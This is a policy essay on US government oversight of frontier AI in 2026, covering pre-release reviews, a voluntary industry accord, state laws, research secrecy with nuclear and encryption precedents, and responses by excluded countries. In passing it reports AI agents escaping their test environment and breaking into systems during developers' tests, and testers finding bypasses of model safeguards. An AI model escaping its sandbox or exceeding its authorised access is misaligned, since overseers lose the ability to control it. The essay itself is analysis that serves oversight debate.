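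The framework leaves out open-weight models. It explicitly states that nothing in it should restrict open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. For now, this exemption makes little difference. The best American open-weight model is about six months behind the best closed models, so it would hardly count as state-of-the-art, and Chinese developers wouldn't volunteer for an American review. Joseph Hoefer, an AI policy lobbyist, told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

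But the exemption would be a serious mistake if an American company ever planned to publish the weights of a frontier model. The government would then spend up to 30 days reviewing releases that a company can reverse, while leaving out published weights, which can't be recalled. A developer could also publish its weights to avoid the review, as it could have done to avoid the licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule.

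### Whether the review is a licence in disguise

Policy groups on the right and the left have described the system as licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology policy group, called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a centre-left research organisation where Conner works, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the Anthropic order implicitly threatened every later developer. Congress has never passed a law giving the president this power over releases. Because officials only make requests, a developer has no formal decision to challenge in court.

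The Center for American Progress also worries that a president could use the process to play favourites. He could secretly name his own party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other party's, or delay one company's model while clearing a competitor's. There is no public evidence that officials have done either. But according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), about 100 organisations had approved access by August, and the government had not explained how it chose them.

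It is less clear whether the system helps incumbents. The largest companies took part in the briefings and can influence the rules, while smaller and open-source laboratories fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval, as Fortune (2026) reports. But only the largest companies have had to delay a product, and the open-source developers who complain of exclusion are exempt. The trusted partners probably gain more, because a bank or security company among them gets a better model weeks before its competitors, whoever developed it.

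The best argument for early access is that it lets operators of important systems find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which could not easily arrange early access for themselves. It also makes sense to keep the tests secret, because a detailed hacking test might teach attackers which methods work, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold.

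The government need not keep the whole review framework secret. De Mooy accepts that officials should review powerful models and classify some technical details, but notes that export rules have long combined public thresholds with secret methods of assessment. A chip maker can look up the limit on processing performance without learning how intelligence agencies use the chips. De Mooy suggests that the government publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the maximum length of a review, the criteria for choosing partners and how to appeal. Under this proposal, if a review reached its time limit, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave their reasons.

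The secrecy may have a less suspicious explanation. Semafor suggests that the science of testing models is so immature that the government has little to hide. If so, publication would be even more useful, because outside experts could point out the tests' weaknesses.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more optimistic about the tests. It argues that the government should make the review mandatory because hacking is unusually easy to measure, since a model either exploits a flaw or it doesn't. The premise is only partly right, because a model that usually fails may still succeed if testers give it enough attempts. A legal threshold would need to specify how many attempts, how much computing power and which tools the model is allowed.

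The James Madison Institute, a free-market research organisation, argues that the government doesn't need the power to compel companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have let government scientists test their models before release since 2024. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. This shows that companies will cooperate with testing, but it is weaker evidence that they would hold back a profitable model because of a bad result.

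### The September accord

The White House tried a different kind of voluntary arrangement after the break-ins of the summer. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

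- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Unlike the June order, the accord covers models still in training, and it says companies should make sure their models don't break into systems in unintended ways. The summer's break-ins happened during developers' own tests, so the accord fits them much better than a hacking test before release does.

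The accord has no legal force. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". It originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

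These dates leave little time for a real audit. The auditors may start work a month before there are any minimum standards to check against, and the committee could meet on the day the standards take effect. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also points out that the auditors have no stated deadline. Each company will choose its own auditor, so the usefulness of the audits will depend largely on what the auditors can see and whether anyone outside the company learns what they find.

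### State laws and bills in Congress

Three states have put similar duties into law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the main requirements for large frontier developers.

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
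| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

None of these duties requires a developer to get a state's permission before releasing a model, so they are weaker than the federal review at holding a model back. They are better in most other respects. Developers can read them, they apply to companies that would rather not cooperate, and a court can decide whether an official has misused them. However, the penalties are small. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

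Congress has several proposals but has not settled on one. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier models, and De Mooy says it returns to the threshold of 10^26 operations. The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious incidents that companies report to it. The Congressional Research Service also mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluations of certain models before companies deploy them. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

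The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. The organisation accuses Trump of abusing such a power, but it accepts that a future model may justify emergency action and that the June order against Anthropic may itself have been legitimate. A statute could let officials act quickly in a real emergency and still make them explain themselves afterwards.

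### What a review can contain

A government review can miss or underrate a serious problem. The Commerce Department's testers reportedly found no significant concerns with Fable before its release. Two days later, Amazon reported a bypass that the testers' colleagues treated as an emergency. The testers had either missed it or not thought it important.

A small team will often miss what a large public finds. Suppose that each ordinary user has a one in a million chance per day of discovering a particular bypass. With 100 million users, about 100 people would find it on the first day. If 20 government testers were each a thousand times as likely to find it, the team would have only a 45% chance of finding it within 30 days. Automated testing can narrow this gap. OpenAI says it used the equivalent of 700,000 hours on an A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search for ways round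 GPT-5.6's safeguards.

When testers find a serious gap and the developer closes it, the benefit is usually temporary. Attackers can no longer exploit the gap in the hosted model, but they can switch to an open-weight model once one can do the same things. For hacking, that has recently taken about four to seven months. The delay is worthwhile against criminals and individuals, but it matters less against a state with its own strong model, which would have gained less from the gap.

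The review also shortens the lead of American models on the market. In early December, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model on sale. If every American developer had waited an extra month before selling its models, the lead would have been about two months, even though Chinese models would have been no better. Waiting might slow Chinese developers slightly if they train on American models' answers, since they can't copy a model that only a small group can use.

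The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to participate, but the large American companies have little choice but to participate while the government can threaten them with export controls. The review therefore mostly covers companies that already filter requests and monitor accounts, and that can withdraw a model. It does not cover Moonshot or DeepSeek, and a mandatory American law would cover them only if they did business in the United States.

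Government review may also miss the strongest American models. The 30 days are counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, so there is no date to count from when a company uses a model only for its own research. Such a model could still escape its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July, or a foreign intelligence service could steal it. The outside auditors that the companies have promised to hire could be more useful against these dangers than a government test, provided they can examine models the companies don't plan to sell.

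## Keeping research and code secret

A company can guard every copy of its model and still lose its lead if other developers learn how to build a similar one. A government might try to keep that knowledge secret too, including research papers, training code and the results of failed experiments. Governments have tried this with several earlier technologies. Their success depended more on what else a person needed to use the knowledge than on how closely they guarded it.

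### Bomb designs and plutonium

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, an idea about the design of a nuclear weapon is secret from the moment someone has it, even if that person has never worked for the government and has read only library books. Other information normally becomes secret only when officials decide that it should be.

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment to test how well nuclear secrecy worked. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, the laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb from open sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The supervising committee accepted messages only in writing, because a member's reaction in person might have revealed that the physicists were on the right track.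 The physicists also needed security clearances, because the law made their own ideas secret as soon as they had them.

After about three person-years of work, the participants in the Nth Country Experiment had a final design for a plutonium bomb. A veteran weapons designer told Dobson, one of the participants, that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima. *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012) explains that the report on the experiment attracted attention in 2003 because it seemed to show that bomb design had essentially no secrets left.

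That reading goes a little too far. According to the Nuclear Museum, two experts, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, found that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with the design, though censors have removed most of the details of their critique. Nobody built the bomb, and the designers were among the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

Getting plutonium was a much larger obstacle. The experiment's report estimated that a country would need a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, which would typically cost $60 million. Running them would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year. Foreign spies and inspectors have almost no chance of noticing three people doing research in a library, but they have a fair chance of finding a reactor.

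President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are only nine today. Secrecy can't be the main reason there are so few, since a small team could produce a plausible design by 1967. The scarcity of nuclear material explains more, along with treaties, alliances and the decision of many governments that they were safer without a bomb.

Secrecy might still have delayed a state that could make its own plutonium. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime American project, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that spying saved the Soviet programme one or two years. Perfect secrecy would therefore have delayed the programme by roughly that long.

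The Livermore physicists thought their one great advantage over the wartime scientists was knowing that a bomb could be built. The United States had revealed that by using one. Silence can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin to urge a bomb programme.

### The hydrogen bomb article

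In 1979 the US government tried to use the Atomic Energy Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article by Howard Morland. Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out roughly how a hydrogen bomb works from public documents and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication in March. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had reached similar conclusions. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article in November.

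The injunction failed because it stopped one magazine while the same clues remained available to everyone else. By going to court, the government also confirmed that Morland was broadly right. But there is no public evidence that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary nuclear bomb to set it off, so it requires the same scarce materials.

### Encryption

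Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It needs no scarce material, and any computer can do it, but the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then closed the case without charges in January 1996. By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book. The export rules didn't restrict books, so a foreign reader could buy one, scan the pages and have a working program.

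Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption method he had devised. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech, and three years later an appeals panel agreed that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The appeals court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The case put pressure on the government, which relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so there was no binding appeals ruling.

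The Clinton administration loosened its controls on encryption more slowly than Cody suggests. Cody writes that it moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list in 1996, once it was clear that nobody could contain published mathematics. Strong products still needed a licence after the move, and officials offered better terms to companies that planned a way for the government to recover customers' keys. Most of the limits on consumer products lasted until January 2000.

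The controls kept strong encryption out of many products that ordinary people used, though they never kept it from a competent foreign programmer. For much of the 1990s, the only encryption software that companies could easily export used 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, took eight days to find one by trying the possibilities on about 120 workstations. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key.

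Many websites and browsers still accepted the weak export-grade keys in 2015, after the rules had ended. That year researchers disclosed FREAK and Logjam, two attacks in which someone intercepts a connection and tricks both ends into using these keys. Breaking one for FREAK took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing. The attacks put Americans at risk too, though the rules had applied only to exports. Requiring companies to sell foreigners a version of an AI model that is worse at finding software flaws could backfire in a similar way, because Americans also use foreign software.

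### Fast computers and hacking tools

The United States also limited exports of fast computers, measuring their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1996 the limit for military buyers in countries such as China and Russia was 2,000 MTOPS. Three years later Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a weapon because it was too fast to export freely to some countries. By January 2002 the limit had risen to 190,000 MTOPS, doubling about every eleven months.

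Officials had to keep raising the limit because office machines could match the speed of a supercomputer from a few years earlier. Capability thresholds for AI models face the same problem.

Another rule failed because of its definition. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 41 countries, extended its controls to "intrusion software", tools that get past a computer's defences. As Cody explains, the wording was so vague that it also covered legitimate security testing. When the Commerce Department proposed an American version in 2015, security researchers objected that they might need a licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its software, and the department withdrew the proposal. The Wassenaar countries exempted the reporting of flaws in 2017, and the United States issued a narrower rule in 2021.

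The 2013 definition was based on what a tool did to a computer, so it also covered tools that defenders use to test their own systems. A secrecy rule for AI research on hacking would have the same problem unless it depended on who was using the work and for what.

### What AI laboratories still publish

Knowledge about AI is like encryption in that millions of honest people can use it and a programmer can send it abroad in seconds. But it is also like bomb design, because knowing how to train a frontier model is of limited use without enough chips, which are scarce.

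AI companies used to publish most of their important methods. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a paper that anyone could read. By April 2025, according to the Financial Times, Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

Companies now tend to publish what their models can do but not how they trained them. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers produced by a model it had not released. Rivals could learn from the papers that such a model was possible, but very little about how to make one.

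Companies also reveal some of their methods when they announce a success. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the standard equations for fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the proof came from about 10,000 AI agents that could message each other. Staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, then passed the most useful ideas between groups. A competitor could copy that arrangement without seeing OpenAI's code.

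Secrecy at a few American companies doesn't stop developers elsewhere from publishing. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish detailed papers about their methods, partly because openness helps them attract users and staff. If the United States banned publication, those papers would stay public, and American researchers would keep reading them while sharing less of their own work.

### People who change jobs

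James Frank, who supervised the Livermore experiment, doubted the popular idea that the secret of the atomic bomb could fit on a few pieces of paper. He thought understanding was much harder to pass on than documents. Sociologists call this kind of understanding tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by working alongside others who already have it. Using an AI training method also takes such skill. An engineer learns which warning signs matter during a long training run and which promising ideas failed when tried on a large model.

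Tacit knowledge is hard to steal from a computer, but employees take it with them when they change jobs. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, enforces almost no agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Someone who accepts such an offer can't legally take files but will still remember which expensive experiments failed.

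Some employees also take confidential files. In 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Prosecution may deter others, but it can't undo a leak once someone else has read the files.

A method is more likely to reach a competitor when more people know it. If 200 people know it and each has a 15% chance of joining a competitor in a given year, about 30 will leave that year, or one every 12 days. If only ten people know it, one will leave about every eight months. But the other 190 might have improved the method or noticed a mistake in it, so a laboratory that restricts knowledge this way will probably learn more slowly.

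### Powers to keep research secret

The US government has less power over private AI research than the nuclear example suggests. Under the usual rules, officials can classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it. That covers work under a military contract, but not a training method that a company discovers with its own money. The Atomic Energy Act does cover private ideas, but only those about nuclear matters.

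Congress could pass a similar law for AI. The hardest part would be defining what counts as secret. Most details of bomb design have few civilian uses, but an improvement in training may make a model better at medicine, translation and hacking at once. Such a law would also face a stronger free-speech challenge than a limit on publishing weights, because a research paper is clearly meant for people to read.

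The government could also use the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the patent office order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency thinks that publishing the patent would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. More than 6,000 have been in force in recent years. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received one for an encryption device he had invented, but the government withdrew the order within months after his university protested.

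These orders apply to inventions in patent applications, so an AI company can avoid them by not filing one. Companies already prefer to keep their training methods as trade secrets, since a patent would reveal them to competitors. The law would therefore mostly affect inventors who had planned to publish, and it would not stop a departing employee from sharing what they know.

Export law has an even larger gap, because the deemed export rule can restrict what a company teaches its foreign staff but doesn't apply to published information. A laboratory that wants to share an unclassified method with a foreign colleague can usually do so by publishing it first.

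### A closed national project

A government-run project would avoid some of these legal limits, because officials could classify work that the government controlled. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. The programme would be modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb.

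Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against a large, secret AI project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They thought China would notice it and might sabotage it rather than wait to see who won. In 1943 a laboratory could be hidden in the desert, but satellites can now find a data centre by its cooling equipment.

President Trump's order launching the Genesis Mission in November 2025 described the task as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, but it did not impose that project's secrecy or move every frontier laboratory to a secure site. It told the Energy Department to build a computing platform for science and to work with universities and companies.

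A closed project could stop staff from moving to competitors and executives from boasting about their methods. But it would need many of the people who now work at private laboratories, including foreigners who might not get a security clearance. It would also need money to replace the sales revenue that helps pay for today's chips. Fuchs's spying went undetected even at the original Manhattan Project, which had about 130,000 workers and wartime discipline. Discipline also could not have stopped another country's scientists from making the same discovery themselves.

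### Two companies, one discovery

An event in October 2026 gave a rare view of how quickly that can happen. Computer scientists had long studied 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. With n variables, there are 2^n combinations. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, every method would need at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0, which would make large cases impractical to solve.

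On 26 October, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the hypothesis was false. Anthropic posted its own refutation within about a day. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) explains that an internal Claude model had found the core method on 16 October, with no human input and independently of OpenAI.

Nobody had found the result in 27 years, yet if Anthropic had said nothing, it would have been the only one to have it for ten days at most. If OpenAI had said nothing, Anthropic could have published whenever it liked. But if both had kept quiet, everyone else might have waited much longer. A government that could silence both companies might therefore keep a result from the public without keeping it from a close competitor.

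The discovery also appears to have been cheap. Anthropic's model found the method using 14 million output tokens, which would cost $700 at an assumed price of $50 per million, not counting failed attempts. Models good enough to do this were scarce, so a secret of this kind may last only until other developers have one.

The result became easier to understand almost as soon as it was public. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 28 October 2026), Lance Fortnow mentions simpler proofs that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted.

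A similar coincidence followed in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of another old conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day. The conjecture concerns how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the companies proved different minimum numbers of operations, which suggests that neither had simply copied the other. The shared date is weaker evidence of simultaneous discovery than it seems, because a company with an unpublished proof has a strong reason to release it as soon as a rival publishes one.

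Two famous coincidences can't show how long secrets usually last. If the gaps between independent discoveries vary at random around an average, with short gaps more common than long ones, a single gap of ten days is consistent with an average of three days to six months. These cases are also famous partly because the companies finished so close together. A fair count would include every result that only one company has found, but outsiders can't see the ones it has kept secret.

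OpenAI also had nothing to gain by keeping the refutation secret, and publishing it brought the company prestige. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method behind OpenAI's best result simply tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such a problem.

### A rumour about fluids

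The Navier–Stokes proof is a better test, because the first team did want to keep its progress quiet. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were working on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. By 22 August they had a computer-checked proof that these equations could break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that they planned to write it up properly before announcing it, but word reached OpenAI.

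On 1 September, OpenAI's staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward. Buckmaster and Alpöge had actually solved an easier, related problem, but the rumour prompted OpenAI to make its own attempt. Its agents solved a different version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours, and staff then moved most of the effort to Navier–Stokes. The proof came on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started. Buckmaster and Alpöge rushed out their own papers two days later.

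OpenAI already had a much stronger model in training and might have tried these problems soon anyway. The two teams had also read the same published work by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so much of what they needed had never been secret. But the rumour evidently affected the timing. As with the Livermore physicists, it helped to believe that something could be done, even without knowing how.

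Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's models in their research, and Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI might have benefited from that work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before publication. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. A laboratory that wants to keep its work secret would therefore be unwise to develop it on a competitor's hosted model.

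### Whether training methods leak as fast

A training method is probably harder to rediscover than a proof. Someone who hears that a rival has proved a theorem knows exactly what to prove, but hearing that a rival's model is better may not reveal which of a hundred changes made the difference. Training methods also take longer to check. OpenAI needed only 17 hours to turn its Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could verify, whereas an idea that improves a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out requires spending money on chips.

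The best-documented example is OpenAI's o1-preview, a model released in September 2024 that worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, but kept the details and the model's full reasoning private. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model with similar abilities, and a paper on how to train it.

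DeepSeek might already have been working on the idea, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's announcement caused the result. But it suggests that hiding the details of a major method may protect it for months rather than years once customers can see what it does. Using a model only internally would give rivals fewer clues and could keep the method secret for longer, but the company would give up sales of the model.

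AI may shorten these delays further. An automated researcher can try many possible explanations for a rival's success, and it can partly replace experience that labs used to have to hire. It will still need chips to test its ideas, so labs with few chips should take longer to rediscover a method. Secrecy and chip controls may therefore work better together than alone.

### When a few months are worth having

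Even a short-lived secret can be valuable if progress is fast. Suppose that better methods halve the computing needed for a given model every h months, and that a company keeps its latest methods secret for d months. Its advantage is then equivalent to having this many times as much computing:

2^(d/h)

If h is nine months, a three-month lead is equivalent to having about 26% more computing than a rival. If h falls to three months, the same lead is equivalent to having twice as much. This is the strongest argument for secrecy, and it applies especially to a company whose AI does much of its research, because the company can use the advantage to find the next method sooner.

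The argument depends on the lead staying the same length. If faster research also lets rivals catch up in one month rather than three, the advantage falls back to 26%. Secrecy becomes more valuable only if discovery speeds up more than rediscovery does, and the cases from 2026 give some reason to doubt that it will.

A company with many small secrets is in a stronger position than one with a single large secret. If ten methods each make training 10% more efficient, together they make it about 2.6 times as efficient. The company is still about a third more efficient than a rival that rediscovers seven of them. Losing one employee or one document would therefore not ruin the company, and a rival might never learn what it was missing.

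The advantage gained from secrecy helps a government that wants its own developers to stay ahead of another state's. It does little against individuals and criminal groups, who don't train their own frontier models. Keeping specific dangerous information secret may help more against them. A recipe for a pathogen or a way around a widely used model's safeguards is narrow enough to define, and most people lose nothing if they can't read it.

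Broad secrecy would also hide information that people need to judge whether a model is safe. If a company discovers that a certain kind of training makes models deceive their users, its competitors may repeat the mistake unless someone tells them. Outside researchers would have to trust the company's account of what it did, and an employee who disagreed with that account might commit a crime by talking about it.

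As a useful compromise, security researchers give software makers time to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days. AI companies could treat new ways around a model's safeguards in much the same way, at least for hosted models, where the developer can install a fix for everyone at once.

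## How countries that are shut out respond

People excluded by a control on AI change their plans, which can undo part of the control's effect. The June 2026 order gave American allies reason to doubt they could rely on American models. Poorer countries have fewer alternatives, mostly models published by others. Many of the best published models come from China, which has now drafted its own export controls.

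### Allies and the June order

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that when Anthropic withdrew its two strongest models, businesses and government users in allied countries lost them without warning and had no remedy in their contracts. The Commerce Department later freed Mythos 5 for selected American organisations four days before it lifted the controls for everyone else. The delay itself hardly mattered, but the order was not reassuring, because it put American defenders first.

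India isn't a treaty ally of the United States, but it had similar worries. In July, Reddy argued in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the new American review system made it much less certain who would get frontier models. Reddy also noted that the trend towards control had extended to proposals for the US government to take stakes in the laboratories, which would make it harder for foreign customers to treat them as ordinary suppliers.

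Governments were funding alternatives well before June, so the order doesn't explain all of that spending. India approved a programme worth about $1.25 billion in 2024. In early 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and that summer South Korea chose five teams to build national models. How much governments have added to such plans because of the order is as hard to observe as the delay a control causes. But the order did change the argument. Woodward and Rogoyski say it demonstrated a risk of dependence that had been theoretical.

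Most companies would do better to keep a backup model than to stop using the American one. Suppose a European bank gains $1 million a year more from an American model than from the best one it could run itself, but would lose $10 million if access were suddenly withdrawn. It should switch if it thinks the chance of a withdrawal is above 10% a year. But if a tested backup is cheap to maintain and cuts the loss to $500,000, the bank should keep the American model even if it expects a withdrawal every year.

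### How much a country can replace

Woodward and Rogoyski base their case on cyber defence. They argue that if the best models help both attackers and defenders, and a foreign government can take them away within days, depending on them is a national security weakness. They cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that, over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 an attempt.

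Most successful intrusions still exploit old software, default passwords and exposed services, and the centre found that attacks by current AI models were fairly easy to detect. A small country with $50 million to spend on cyber defence would probably do better to secure its hospitals' computers than to train a model.

A country that is shut out couldn't train a very good model of its own. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of a leading model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. A country that starts with a tenth of the leader's budget and never raises it would have between 1/80 and 1/430 of the leader's budget after three years.

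Switzerland's Apertus shows what a capable public project can do. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre published the model in September 2025. It has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, training took about 6 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The project trained Swiss engineers and produced a model whose data anyone can inspect, but the model is not a realistic replacement for Mythos.

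Following the leaders at a distance is more realistic. If the cost of matching a given model halves every six and a half months, a country with a tenth of the original budget can match it after about 22 months. But open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by three to seven months, so the national model would arrive more than a year after an equally good model that is free to download. Building one is therefore a poor use of money if the goal is capability, but it makes more sense as insurance in case such free models stop being available.

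Woodward and Rogoyski therefore distinguish training frontier models, which they think is out of reach for nearly every state, from controlling inference, the running of a finished model. The minimum of 64 chips needed to run Kimi K3 would cost about $2.6 million at $40,000 each. A single training run of 10^26 operations would take roughly 94 million hours on an H100 at 30% of its maximum speed, or about $190 million at an assumed $2 an hour, excluding failed experiments. A government would need many more than 64 chips to serve its whole civil service, but it could start with one ministry.

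The quality of the substitute would depend on the month. In the British and American tests of July 2026, K3 completed the simulated corporate attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. Those models ran without their usual safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them. By December, K3's successor was about level with Mythos, the model that allies had lost access to in June. On that evidence, a country that relied on downloads would have been about five months behind at hacking and at the defensive work that uses the same skills.

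Woodward and Rogoyski also conclude that this substitute is more exposed to politics than people assume. South Korea met one version of the problem in January 2026, when it dropped the internet company Naver from its national model programme after Naver used a component that Alibaba had trained. The decision kept the programme independent but ruled out a shortcut that every competitor abroad can take.

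The rest of their strategy is to negotiate guarantees of access, pool computing with neighbours, keep skilled people at home and improve basic security. The guarantees look like the weakest part, because the government that gives them can break them and cut off access within an afternoon. A promised notice period might still be worth having. Ninety days would give a hospital time to switch to another model, and Washington could keep an exception for real emergencies.

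### Countries that can only download

Even the modest version of sovereignty is difficult for most of the world. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a 2024 survey which found that only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions and only 30 had regions with the chips AI uses. China and the United States together had 49 regions with these chips, and all other countries had 52. A country without the chips can send its data to a foreign company or run a small model on ordinary servers. The second option requires someone else to have trained and published the model, which is why Gomes considers open weights one of the main routes to AI for poorer countries.

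Cheap access to a foreign company's model still leaves a country dependent on that company, and it doesn't give the country the means to adapt a model to its own languages and laws. Gomes considers the objection that falling prices will solve the problem on their own. The price of answers from a model as good as GPT-3.5, the one behind the original ChatGPT, dropped more than 280-fold in under two years.

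Gomes also argues that restricting open weights may make the world less safe. He says people who lose access will keep using AI through smuggled chips, unapproved tools and suppliers outside Western rules, where nobody can monitor them. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their staff were using banned AI tools.

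This evidence only weakly supports the claim. The smugglers were responding to limits on chips, and the disobedient staff were mostly using public hosted services, whose owners can see what users do. The logic is also flawed, because someone who runs a downloaded model on a private machine is already out of sight, so taking the download away can't make that person harder to watch. It might even push some people towards a hosted service that keeps records.

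The argument works much better against limits on hosted models, such as the June order. Suppose that 100 people want to misuse a hosted American model and that its safeguards stop 70 of them. If the government shuts all 100 out and 40 turn to an open-weight model with no safeguards, the number of working attackers rises from 30 to 40. But if the open-weight model is only half as useful to them, the harm falls to the equivalent of 20. In general, shutting people out backfires if

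s × q > m

where s is the share of would-be attackers who switch, q is how useful the substitute is compared with the original, and m is the share whom the original's safeguards would have missed. Nobody has good figures for s or m. But q has been rising as open-weight models improve, which makes Gomes's fear more plausible than it was when he wrote in April.

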